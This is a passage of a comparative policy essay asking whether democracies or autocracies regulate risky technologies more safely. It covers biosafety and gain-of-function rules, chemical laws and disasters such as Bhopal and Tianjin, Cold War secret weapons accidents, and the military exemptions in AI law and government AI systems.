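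### Which laws bind private laboratories?

| Rules | Whom they bind | Do they cover private laboratories without public funding? |
|---|---|---|
| China's Biosecurity Law (in force since 2021) | Organisations and individuals in China | Yes |
| British health and safety law | All employers that work with pathogens | Yes |
| EU directives on biological agents and genetically modified microorganisms | Employers and laboratories, through each member state's own law | Yes |
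| US select agent rules | Anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin above exempt amounts | Yes, but only for listed agents |
| US policy on high-risk research (2026) | Institutions and researchers with federal life science funding | No |
| NIH biosafety guidelines | Institutions with support from the National Institutes of Health | No |

China's law requires laboratories to obtain approval or register, and forbids individuals from setting up their own. It also bans officials and organisations from concealing or delaying disease reports they are required to make. But those reports go to the authorities, which decide what to publish about a serious incident, so the public may learn little even when the duty to report is strict.

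In the United States, public access to accident reports depends on which rules apply. Institutions under the NIH guidelines must report significant accidents within 30 days and possible exposures in BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories immediately. Anyone can request these reports under freedom of information law (NIH, 2026). The guidelines cover only research with genetically engineered material, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards. By contrast, the law on select agents keeps many details about individual laboratories confidential for security reasons.

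American policy on the riskiest research has changed quickly. On 5 May 2025, the White House ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, in the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Two days later, the NIH announced that it would accept no new applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

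The order allowed 120 days to revise or replace the previous rules, but the replacement took more than 14 months, arriving in July 2026. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

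Institutions with federal funding must also report privately funded work of this kind, though the government may treat the information as confidential. The policy only "strongly encourages" laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

The order's critics include the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight. He thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them study tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

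This fits the earlier argument about veto points. A president could cut off public money within days, but could not extend the ban to private laboratories without Congress. The government rewrote its policies on dual-use or gain-of-function research in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026, each time without a new law, so a future president could reverse the latest version the same way. The select agent rules are harder to abandon because they rest on an act of Congress.

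### COVID-19 and access to evidence

The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) asserts that a laboratory incident "likely caused" it. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to transmission from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not given the group the genetic sequences it wanted from early patients, or enough information about animals at Wuhan's markets and safety at the city's laboratories. The WHO also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the origin.

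Investigators in Birmingham had far better access. They examined the laboratory's records, tested its equipment and took blood samples from 90 staff. They still could not find out how the virus reached Parker, so full access to the Wuhan laboratories might not settle every question. But it could confirm or rule out some explanations, for example by showing whether a laboratory had the virus before the outbreak.

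China's refusal to release the records is weak evidence of a leak, because a government that routinely controls information might withhold them anyway. Suppose it would withhold them with 90% probability after a leak and 80% probability without one. Someone who initially put the chance of a leak at 50% should then raise it only to 53%. The Soviet government concealed the cause of the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, but governments also hide embarrassing records that would not prove an accident.

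Even a proven leak would not be purely a failure of Chinese regulation. The 2025 executive order criticises the NIH for approving federal funding of life science research in China and other countries where American oversight is limited.

The missing evidence also limits any comparison of regimes by deaths from laboratory accidents. COVID-19 has killed at least seven million people, far more than all known laboratory accidents combined. China would have by far the worst record in the world if the virus came from a laboratory, but those deaths don't belong in the comparison if it came from animals.

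## What do chemical disasters and chemical laws show?

Regime type has little to do with how strict a country's chemical laws are. China makes companies obtain approval before they produce or import a new chemical in large quantities, while until 2016 the United States let them go ahead if the regulator did nothing for 90 days. The laws of the European Union and the United States also differ a good deal. In democracies as well as in China, major accidents have followed gaps in the rules or a failure to enforce them. Research inside China shows that enforcement depends heavily on what officials stand to gain or lose.

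### Who has to prove that a chemical is safe?

The EU's main chemicals law is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which took effect in 2007. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency before making or importing one tonne or more of it a year. The company must collect data on the substance's properties and uses and assess the hazards itself, according to *Registration*, guidance from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority. At 10 tonnes a year or more, it must also submit a report on how to control the risks, according to the French research organisation CNRS.

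In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put more of the burden on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production, but it only had to supply the safety data it already had. To demand more tests, the EPA generally needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people would be exposed to it, and evidence of danger could often come only from those tests. If the EPA did nothing, the company could start production. In 2005, the audit office of the US Congress reported that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The Act also left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without a review.

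Congress changed the Act in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on every new chemical. As the campaign group Safer Chemicals Healthy Families points out, the EPA can no longer let the review period run out. If it lacks enough information, it must restrict the chemical or order tests. Similar rules apply to significant new uses of a chemical. The company must give 90 days' notice and wait for the EPA's decision (Federal Register, 2019).

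China's current rules for new substances took effect in 2021. A company that plans to make or import 10 tonnes or more of a new substance a year needs a full registration, with test data and an assessment of the environmental risk. Experts review the application, and the environment ministry grants or refuses it. A simpler registration covers 1 to 10 tonnes, and below 1 tonne the company only files a record.

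Suppose a company invents an additive for plastics and wants to sell 20 tonnes of it a year in each market. In the EU, the company would have to fill any gaps in the required data, often with new tests, and write the risk report. The European Chemicals Agency would check within three weeks that the file was complete. The company could then sell the additive without approval, although the agency could examine the data later and the EU could restrict the additive's use.

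In the United States, the company could send its notice without running new tests. The EPA would probably estimate the risk from the additive's chemical structure and data on similar substances. In China, the company would need test data and the ministry's approval.

| | Must the company supply a minimum set of data? | What must the regulator do first? | What if the regulator does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
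| EU | Yes | Check that the file is complete | Sales can begin after three weeks |
| United States before 2016 | No | Nothing | Production can begin after 90 days |
| United States since 2016 | No, but the EPA can order tests | Decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk | Production cannot begin |
| China since 2021 | Yes | Approve the registration | Production or import cannot begin |

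The EPA's first four decisions under the 2016 US law all relied on chemical structure and data on similar substances, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, and all four chemicals passed. The EPA's *TSCA Section 5(a)(3) Determination for Premanufacture Notice (PMN) P-16-0486* (2019) covers a chlorinated compound that a company wanted to use at a single site as an intermediate in making a refrigerant. The agency found no other known uses and concluded that the compound was not likely to pose an unreasonable risk.

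On paper, the Chinese system requires data, as the EU's does, and a decision, as the American one does. The weakest of the four systems was used by a democracy for 40 years.

### Recent changes in Europe and the United States

The EU has dropped a plan to make REACH stricter. The European Commission announced a revision in 2020 and drafted one in 2025, but its review board rejected the draft that September. On 27 April 2026, the environment commissioner told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). This probably ends plans to make companies register polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics. The Commission can still change the technical annexes of REACH without the Parliament, and may do so to require more data on substances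 sold in small quantities.

Member states had pressed for the decision, notably Germany, which has a large chemical industry. The German industry association welcomed it, according to C&I's *EU REACH regulation*. The Norwegian site Europalov reports that the Commission has also proposed simpler rules on labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers, which it expects to save companies at least €363 million a year.

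This fits the earlier prediction about veto points, since opponents stopped a stricter law but the existing one remains in force. The EU still uses it. Between 2022 and July 2026, the EU adopted 11 restrictions on hazardous substances, and 6 more were in the final stages, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

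The United States tightened its chemical rules in January 2025, when the EPA stopped letting companies use the exemption for small volumes to avoid a full review of new PFAS, a group of chemicals that break down extremely slowly.

### Is Europe more cautious than the United States?

In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argues that American rules on pesticides, car emissions, new drugs and chemicals were usually stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that EU rules have usually been stricter since then. REACH is one of Vogel's examples.

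Vogel gives three reasons for the change. Europeans became more dissatisfied with existing regulation than Americans did. Republicans in Congress turned against environmental rules, while conservative politicians in Europe often supported them. American agencies increasingly had to justify new rules with formal risk assessments, while the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a technology when its risks are still uncertain.

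In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested this on 100 risks drawn at random from a list they had compiled of almost 3,000. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they judged which side had the stricter written rules on each risk, scoring it +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States and 0 for a tie. The average score over the whole period was almost exactly zero, and by 2004 Europe was ahead by less than 0.1.

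Europe had become relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time. Europe and the United States were equally strict throughout on 33 risks, the most common pattern, but 12 of these were ties only because the researchers found no information about the rules.

*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a reply to reviews of both sides' books, concludes that there was no major overall shift. Only 5% of the sampled risks showed the complete reversal that Vogel describes. The paper also rejects one of Vogel's three reasons. American presidents began requiring cost-benefit analysis of new regulations at least a decade before 1990, and the EU adopted a similar practice from 2001, so the use of such analysis cannot easily explain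 why Europe became stricter in the 1990s.

The random sample is better evidence about regulation as a whole, because Vogel chose prominent cases. But it gives minor and major risks the same weight, so its average would not show whether Europe became stricter mostly on the major ones.

The two sides agree about chemicals. Wiener and colleagues found in their case studies that Europe became more precautionary about toxic chemicals, and Vogel writes for LSE that European testing requirements are now much more stringent than American ones. Wiener and colleagues also found that the United States became more precautionary about fine particle pollution, smoking and mad cow disease. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already concluded that such differences depend more on the particular risk than on national systems.

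Two rich, democratic systems can differ this much over chemicals, so when Chinese and American law differ on a single technology, that is weak evidence that regime type caused the difference.

### Seveso, Bhopal, West and Tianjin

| Accident | What happened | Failure beforehand | Harm | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso, Italy, 1976 | A chemical reactor overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin | Local authorities had no plan for a toxic release | No immediate deaths, about 200 people with a severe skin disease | European directive on major accidents in 1982 |
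| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant, which released toxic gas | Several safety systems were switched off or out of order | More than 5,000 deaths in official compensation records, over 15,000 by some estimates | Environment law in 1986, stricter factory law in 1987 |
| West, Texas, 2013 | A fire set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate at a fertiliser depot | Federal accident-prevention rules did not cover ammonium nitrate | 15 deaths, more than 260 injuries | Stricter accident-prevention rule in 2017, mostly reversed in 2019 |
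| Tianjin, China, 2015 | A fire set off about 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate at a port warehouse | The warehouse was too close to homes and had operated for months without a licence | 173 deaths, 798 injuries | Inspection campaign, then a national law on hazardous chemicals in 2026 |

Italy was a democracy when a chemical plant near Seveso released a toxic cloud in 1976, but people nearby learned of the danger slowly. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities that the cloud contained dioxin, and evacuations began 16 days after the accident, compared with about a day and a half at Chernobyl. The delay began with a private company that had its own reasons to keep quiet. The European Community's 1982 Seveso Directive therefore made companies report major hazards to the authorities and required that people living nearby be given safety information.

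Bhopal is a harder case for Sen's argument because India had both a free press and elections. A leak at the plant killed a worker in 1981, and from 1982 the local journalist Rajkumar Keswani repeatedly warned in print that a much larger accident could happen. Neither the company nor the state government did enough in response. Congress, which ran both the national and state governments, still won every parliamentary seat in the state in the general election held within weeks of the disaster, although the assassination of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in October 1984 probably mattered far more to voters.

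The courts did little better. Union Carbide, the American company that owned just over half of the plant's operator, settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989. That was less than $100,000 for each officially recorded death, even with nothing set aside for the hundreds of thousands of injuries. An Indian court did not convict former managers until 2010, when it sentenced them to two years in prison.

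West and Tianjin are useful to compare because ammonium nitrate exploded in both places. In Texas, much of the problem was a gap in the law. The EPA's accident-prevention programme covered the depot's ammonia but not its ammonium nitrate, and federal workplace inspectors had last visited in 1985. The company had $1 million in liability insurance, but the damage exceeded $100 million, which illustrates the limits of liability described earlier.

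The EPA's accident-prevention programme still does not cover ammonium nitrate. The agency issued stricter rules in 2017, reversed most of them in 2019, issued new ones in 2024 and announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider those. Neither the 2017 nor the 2024 rules added ammonium nitrate to the programme's list of substances.

In Tianjin, the rules were adequate but officials ignored them. Chinese standards required 1,000 metres between a warehouse of this kind and the nearest homes, but some apartment blocks were about 600 metres away. One of the warehouse's hidden owners was the son of a former police chief at the port. The authorities suspended or closed about 50 websites for spreading "rumours" about the explosion, but they published a detailed investigation within six months. By November 2016, courts had convicted 49 people, including 25 officials. China punished those responsible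 much faster and more severely than India did after Bhopal.

### Political connections and worker deaths

The Tianjin owners' connections seem to be part of a wider pattern. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied publicly listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013 in industries such as mining, chemicals, metals and construction. Their data cover 1,332 worker deaths over 1,475 company-years. They counted a company as connected if a top executive had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a provincial or central government post of at least that rank.

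Connected companies had 0.084 deaths per 1,000 workers a year, compared with 0.024 at unconnected companies. Connected companies were also larger and more often state-owned, but after adjusting for such differences, Fisman and Wang estimated that their death rate was still two to three times as high. The gap also appeared within the same company when a connected executive arrived or left, so lasting differences between companies cannot explain it.

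Connections seem to have protected companies from inspectors only until someone died. Connected companies had fewer reports of major safety violations than other companies in years without a fatal accident, but the same rate in years with one. After a fatal accident, their share prices fell by as much as 9% relative to those of unconnected companies over 30 trading days, apparently because investors expected them to lose their special treatment.

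Companies choose their executives, so the study is not an experiment. A company that is about to take on riskier work might hire a former official to help obtain the permits, and its death rate would then rise because of both the work and the connection. Differences in reporting are less of a worry, because if well-connected companies find it easier to hide deaths, the true gap is larger than the estimate. The study also covers only China, so it cannot show whether connections lead to more deaths there than in a democracy. Japan is a democracy, and its nuclear industry had a similarly close relationship with its regulator.

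The data also show reporting bias. The share of companies that reported at least one death rose eightfold between 2007 and 2008, when stricter disclosure rules took effect.

### Death ceilings

China's central government tried to change officials' incentives directly. In 2004 it began giving each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year, and officials could miss a promotion if their province exceeded it. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provincial authorities had adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which applied the same principle to safety regulators and other local officials.

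The policy appeared to work. In the 2015 study, worker death rates fell after provinces adopted the promotion rules, mostly at connected companies, as one would expect if officials had previously been reluctant to inspect them.

But Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found signs that officials were manipulating the figures. If a province has a ceiling of 100 deaths and reports honestly, it should be about as likely to record 101 as 99, because nobody can control accidents that precisely. Instead, the reported numbers changed abruptly at the ceiling for every category of accidental death. Officials could have produced this pattern by concealing deaths or recording them in a category that was still below its ceiling.

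Some of the improvement was probably real. Provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives reported larger declines in deaths, which suggests that the policy worked better when it included the officials who supervise companies. However, those officials also had more reason to falsify their reports. A break at the ceiling reveals manipulation only among provinces close to it, so it does not show how many deaths officials hid in total. The fall in deaths at politically connected companies may also reflect false reporting, since those companies can most easily hide deaths.

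These results fit well with the earlier theory that subordinates in an autocracy hide bad news. Setting a target for deaths gave officials a stronger reason both to prevent accidents and to conceal them, and the central government could not easily tell which they were doing.

### Can strict environmental rules cause accidents?

China revised its Environmental Protection Law in 2014, and the new version took effect in January 2015. It removed the cap of 1 million yuan on fines, allowed fines to accumulate daily until a company complied, and made pollution control part of how the government evaluates local officials. The government enforced the stricter law, the number of penalties rose sharply, and the air became cleaner.

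Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Dying to Survive*, argue that it also made factories more dangerous. They collected news reports of industrial accidents, excluding those in coal mines, in 288 Chinese cities from 2008 to 2017, and compared how accidents changed after 2014 in heavily polluting industries and in other industries. The two had followed similar trends before that year. Afterwards, heavily polluting industries had 0.172 more accidents per city per year, relative to the others, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 60% increase.

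Their explanation is that companies short of money paid for pollution control by cutting safety spending. Among publicly traded companies, safety spending fell in heavily polluting industries relative to other industries after 2014. Of 1,443 companies that had at least one accident during the period, 371 had received environmental penalties, and accidents became more likely after a company's first penalty.

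The word "increase" is misleading, though, because the estimate is relative and total reported accidents were falling. In the 47 cities where the government enforced pollution rules most strictly, recorded accidents in less polluting industries fell by 0.529 a year relative to other cities, while those in heavily polluting industries fell by about 0.06. The gap between the two types of industry widened in these cities because accidents fell in the less polluting industries and hardly changed in the others.

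Pollution rules may have kept the dirtiest industries from sharing in an improvement elsewhere, which would still be a harm. Censorship is another possible explanation. The government tightened its control of the press from 2013, and if newspapers stopped reporting small accidents but could not ignore large ones, the count would fall most in industries where accidents tend to be small. Chen and colleagues tested this and got similar results both when they counted only accidents with no more than three deaths and when they added official records. Censorship is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but it could still have reduced coverage of some industries more than others.

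Their main example is also doubtful. In 2019 an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui killed 78 people. Regulators had fined the plant ten times for environmental violations, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this pressure led it to neglect safety. But the official investigation found that the explosion began in chemical waste that the company had stored illegally for years. Removing the waste would have met the environmental rules and prevented the accident. The fines totaled at least 1.6 million yuan (roughly $240,000), which was evidently not enough to make the company remove it.

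### Strict rules that nobody checks

Europe's chemical rules are also stricter in writing than in practice. In 2018, the European Chemicals Agency found that about three-quarters of the registrations it checked lacked important safety information. The agency tends to pick files that look deficient, so the figure for all registrations is probably lower. Companies were still selling these substances legally, because the first check only establishes that a file has something in every required section.

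China's registration rules have a different weakness. When they took effect in 2021, the highest fine they allowed was 30,000 yuan, less than $5,000. A full set of safety tests can cost many times as much, so a company that expected only a fine would save money by breaking the rules.

In the United States, much depends on how each administration applies the law. The Environmental Defense Fund (2020), a campaign group, accused the EPA of failing to protect workers who handle new chemicals, and of relying on separate rules about new uses when it should have issued binding orders. The country also has few workplace inspectors. With the staff they had in 2013, when the West depot exploded, federal inspectors would have needed more than a century to visit every workplace once.

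Regime type makes more difference to who can find out about weak enforcement. The European agency publishes the results of its checks, and American campaign groups can obtain EPA decisions and challenge them in court. Chinese researchers had enough data to expose the manipulation of death figures and the effects of political connections, but later researchers may not have it. According to Chen and colleagues, China's work safety agency stopped releasing information on industrial accidents in 2018, and news reports of them almost disappeared.

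## Are democracies as careful when the technology is military and secret?

If public scrutiny makes democracies safer, their advantage should shrink when weapons programmes are secret, because voters, journalists and judges can only punish carelessness they know about. Five Cold War cases suggest that the United States and Britain ran their weapons programmes more safely than the Soviet Union did, but public scrutiny explains little of the difference. The two democracies admitted accidents quickly when outsiders could see the damage, but otherwise kept their secrets for about as long as the Soviet government did.

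### Three releases from plutonium plants

The Hanford plant in Washington state made plutonium for American nuclear weapons. On 3 December 1949, in a secret test called the Green Run, its staff deliberately released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. The fullest account comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994.

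Hanford's staff normally let used fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, so that most of the iodine decayed. Scrubbers then removed about 90% of the rest from the exhaust. For the Green Run, the staff dissolved the fuel after 16 days and left the scrubbers off. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so skipping at least 74 days of cooling left roughly 600 times as much of it in the fuel. Without the scrubbers, about ten times as much of that iodine escaped. The cloud hung over the area for several days, and readings on vegetation reached 400 times the permanent limit meant to protect livestock.

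ACHRE estimated that the Green Run caused 0.04 fatal cancers among the 30,000 people exposed, so it probably killed nobody. This was partly luck, because the planners did not know that people take in most of the iodine through milk. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, wrote afterwards that the site's safety staff would resist a repeat, but nobody outside the programme knew enough to object.

On 10 October 1957, a fire broke out at Windscale, in north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British weapons. It released about 20,000 curies of iodine-131 by the original estimate, two and a half times as much as the Green Run. Officials banned milk from 500 square kilometres of farmland and compensated the farmers, so the public learned of the accident within days.

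The public did not learn the full cause. The physicist William Penney led an inquiry that finished on 26 October, and on 8 November the government published its own paper based on the findings. Penney's report became public only in January 1988, according to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017), which reprints it. Davies (2017) recounts in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the report because the failings it described could have jeopardised nuclear cooperation with the United States.

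Some of the information was public but had little effect. In 1958, two scientific papers by Atomic Energy Authority staff mentioned that the fire had also released polonium, a highly toxic radioactive metal. Yet in 1983, after press reports had drawn attention to the polonium, the government's radiation advisers were still working out what it meant for their estimate of the health effects (Hansard, 1983).

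Eleven days before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling failed. About 2 million curies spread beyond the site. In *The Kyshtym Explosion*, the historian Kate Brown describes how soldiers told farmers to bury their crops and children did this work with their bare hands. The authorities moved 1,100 people from the three nearest villages within two weeks. They moved another 2,280 after about eight months, and 8,300 after 11 to 22 months. Some people kept using land in the prohibited zone because officials had not told them it was contaminated.

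The government took more care of the people it needed. In the months after the explosion, about 3,000 employees left the closed city where the plant's workers lived. Managers then kept contaminated vehicles out of the city, and some of those who had left asked to come back. Prisoners in nearby barracks had to stay. This is close to what selectorate theory predicts, even though none of these people had a real vote.

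The cancer estimates don't show which accident was worse. Researchers attribute about 26 cancer deaths over 50 years to the Mayak explosion, but that figure covers only the roughly 21,400 people who lived near the worst contamination. According to EBSCO, a 2007 study modelled how the radioactive material from Windscale spread and estimated that it caused about 240 cancers. A very small risk to millions of people can produce a larger total than a much higher risk to a few villages.

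### Nerve agent in Utah and anthrax in the Urals

On 13 March 1968, an Army jet sprayed the nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Sheep in a nearby valley began dying the next day, and about 6,400 died in all, according to Utah History to Go's *Chemical Weapons Testing Created Controversy at Dugway*. Officials denied running any tests. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) reports that on 21 March, Senator Frank Moss released a Pentagon document confirming the spraying. Ranchers said the denials had kept them from treating their animals, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024).

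The Army paid the ranchers $1 million without fully accepting blame. An Army laboratory had concluded by 1970 that the evidence against VX was "incontrovertible", but the public did not see its report until a newspaper obtained it in 1998, according to the Washington Poison Center. The Army also insisted that no people had been affected. Deseret News reported in *Like Sheep to the Slaughter* that documents it obtained under freedom of information law suggest at least one family may have been exposed.

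In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more patients if they had known what they were treating. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues later established the source by mapping the victims (*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, 1994). Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died farther along the same line.

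In both cases, denial made it harder to treat the victims, but the Soviet government had more to hide. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the work at Sverdlovsk, while no treaty banned the test at Dugway. A democracy caught breaking a treaty might also have kept up its denial for longer than a week.

### Years until disclosure

| Case | First official admission | Delay | Main technical findings public | Delay |
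|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Run, United States, December 1949 | February 1986 | 36 years | From 1986, in stages | At least 36 years |
| Mayak, Soviet Union, September 1957 | June 1989 | 32 years | 1989–90 | 32 years or more |
| Windscale, Britain, October 1957 | October 1957 | Days | January 1988 | 30 years |
| Dugway, United States, March 1968 | March 1968 | 8 days | January 1998 | 30 years |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, April 1979 | 1992 | 13 years | 1994, by independent scientists | 15 years |

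The democracies were much faster to disclose what had happened only where the damage was visible. British officials could not ban milk without giving a reason, and Utah ranchers whose sheep had died could complain to a senator. The Soviet government demolished more than 20 villages and still said nothing in public. The Green Run left no visible damage, and the American government concealed it for longer than the Soviet government concealed Mayak.

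The technical findings took about as long to emerge under either system, but in different ways. At Hanford, activists asked for documents, and the Department of Energy made 19,000 pages public. A senator then asked Congress's audit office to look for similar cases. It reported twelve in 1993, and further research raised the number of secret radiation releases to several hundred, as ACHRE recounts. The Penney report came out under a British rule that opened most government papers after 30 years. These procedures were slow, but they didn't depend on a change of regime. They also add to reporting bias, because the table leaves out any Soviet release that nobody has admitted.

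The United States also helped to hide a Soviet nuclear accident. The CIA had a clear picture of the Mayak explosion by 1960 but kept it from the public. Thomas Rabl's essay for the Environment & Society Portal attributes this partly to fear that Americans would ask about Hanford.

### Were the democracies safer?

Routine operations are better evidence than single accidents. From 1944 to 1947, Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131, about eighty times as much as the Green Run. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission then took over from the Army and reviewed the plant's safety. By 1949, daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. The Mayak plant dumped waste into a river from 1949 to 1952, causing radiation sickness in villages downstream, and 17,245 of its workers received excessive doses between 1948 and 1958, according to Rabl.

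Nuclear submarines allow a closer comparison because the American and Soviet navies ran similar machines in secret. The American navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Soviet navy had at least three fatal ones, in 1961, 1968 and 1985. If the two navies had been equally safe and had similar exposure, there would be a one in eight chance of all three accidents being Soviet. That is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the record of the plutonium plants.

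The public did not know about the emissions at Hanford, so public pressure cannot explain the improvement there. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union, had not recently fought a war on its own soil and was ahead in the arms race, so it could slow production more easily. Its safety staff also seem to have had more influence, though they did not prevent the Green Run.

The threat of lawsuits may even have encouraged secrecy. ACHRE found a 1946 memo recording that Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, wanted its health reports classified separately. The memo's author believed the purpose was to "safeguard the project against being sued".

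Democracies were better at compensation and reform once an accident became public, although both were incomplete. Congress restricted open-air tests of lethal chemical agents in 1969, the year after the sheep died. Britain created a nuclear inspectorate in 1959, but it initially had no power over Windscale because the law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's sites. People living downwind of Hanford began suing in 1990, and the last cases were not settled until 2015. The Soviet Union rehoused the villagers it moved but continued its illegal biological weapons programme after Sverdlovsk.

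### Russia after 1985

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, but the Soviet government did not acknowledge the 1957 Mayak explosion until June 1989, three months after the country's first competitive national elections. Officials said they had kept silent because the plant was military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Deseret News reported that the admission came during a debate in the region over building a nuclear power station. Even after the admission, television executives held back a medical commission's findings for a year, until September 1991.

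Boris Yeltsin's conduct shows the effect of the change most clearly. He was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the anthrax outbreak. In 1992, as Russia's elected president, he told President George H. W. Bush that the American allegations were true, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. That year Russia granted pensions to the victims' families. Yeltsin may have had other motives, since he wanted American help and the admission discredited the old regime.

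Russian and American scientists jointly studied the health of about 30,000 Mayak workers and more than 60,000 residents for almost three decades. The American government stopped funding the work after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so this loss of information was not due to Russian secrecy alone (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*, 2025).

Other events do suggest such a return. In 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, probably to Mayak, but Russia denied responsibility. In 2019, an explosion during a missile test on the White Sea killed at least five people, and hospital staff treated the injured without being told about the radiation. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had been similarly uninformed forty years earlier.

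### Military exclusions in AI law

AI rules also separate civilian from military uses, in democracies and in China alike.

| | Rule | Wording that limits it | Who sets rules for military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act (2024), Article 2(3) | Exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Each member state |
| United States | White House budget office's rules for federal agencies (2025) | Exempt AI used as "a component of a National Security System" | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
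| China | Generative AI measures (2023), Article 2 | Cover those who "provide services to the public" (in translation) | The Central Military Commission |

The EU exclusion follows from the Union's treaties, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". It also covers private contractors, but only for systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act still applies to the police version.

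China's measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exempts an army's internal system, as well as a company's, so the measures need no separate military exception. The American exclusion applies only to rules for federal agencies, because the United States has no general AI law from which to exempt the military.

### Six government AI systems

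In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined how six AI systems were developed, used and overseen: American number-plate cameras, British facial recognition vans, a welfare fraud detector in Amsterdam, Israel's Lavender system for identifying military targets, a Chinese policing platform in Xinjiang, and facial recognition on the Moscow metro. The researchers found no clear pattern between regimes in the features that enable repression, though they had expected large differences. Systems under direct executive control, especially that of security and military bodies, often escaped formal oversight.

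Lavender reportedly had an error rate of about 10%. The Israeli military said that analysts checked each target against its rules and international law. According to the investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male.

The study doesn't show that regime type is irrelevant, because it covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough information about them was available in English, and it didn't examine features that might prevent abuse. Its evidence also shows some advantage for democracies. Only the Dutch and British systems had known outside evaluations, and Amsterdam was the only government to formally abandon its system, after audits found bias. Information about oversight was scarcest for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli military systems. V-Dem classifies Israel as a democracy, but in this respect its military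 system was more like those of the autocracies than like the civilian systems of other democracies.

### Do military priorities lower safety standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the supposed AI race with China is leading the American military to accept more risk. Safety engineers normally start with the most risk that society will accept, then test whether a system stays below that threshold in a particular use. At the strictest of four standard levels, for example, an emergency shutdown may fail at most once in 10,000 uses. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have instead promoted general tests of what a model can do, which reveal little about whether it is safe for choosing targets or commanding troops. Corporate secrecy and military classification also make the results hard for outsiders to check.

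The paper's argument is about incentives, and it does not measure whether they have made any system in use less safe. It also presents Cold War nuclear safety as a model of democratic decision-making. That may be fair for civilian power stations, but officials at Hanford exceeded their own safety limits without telling the public.

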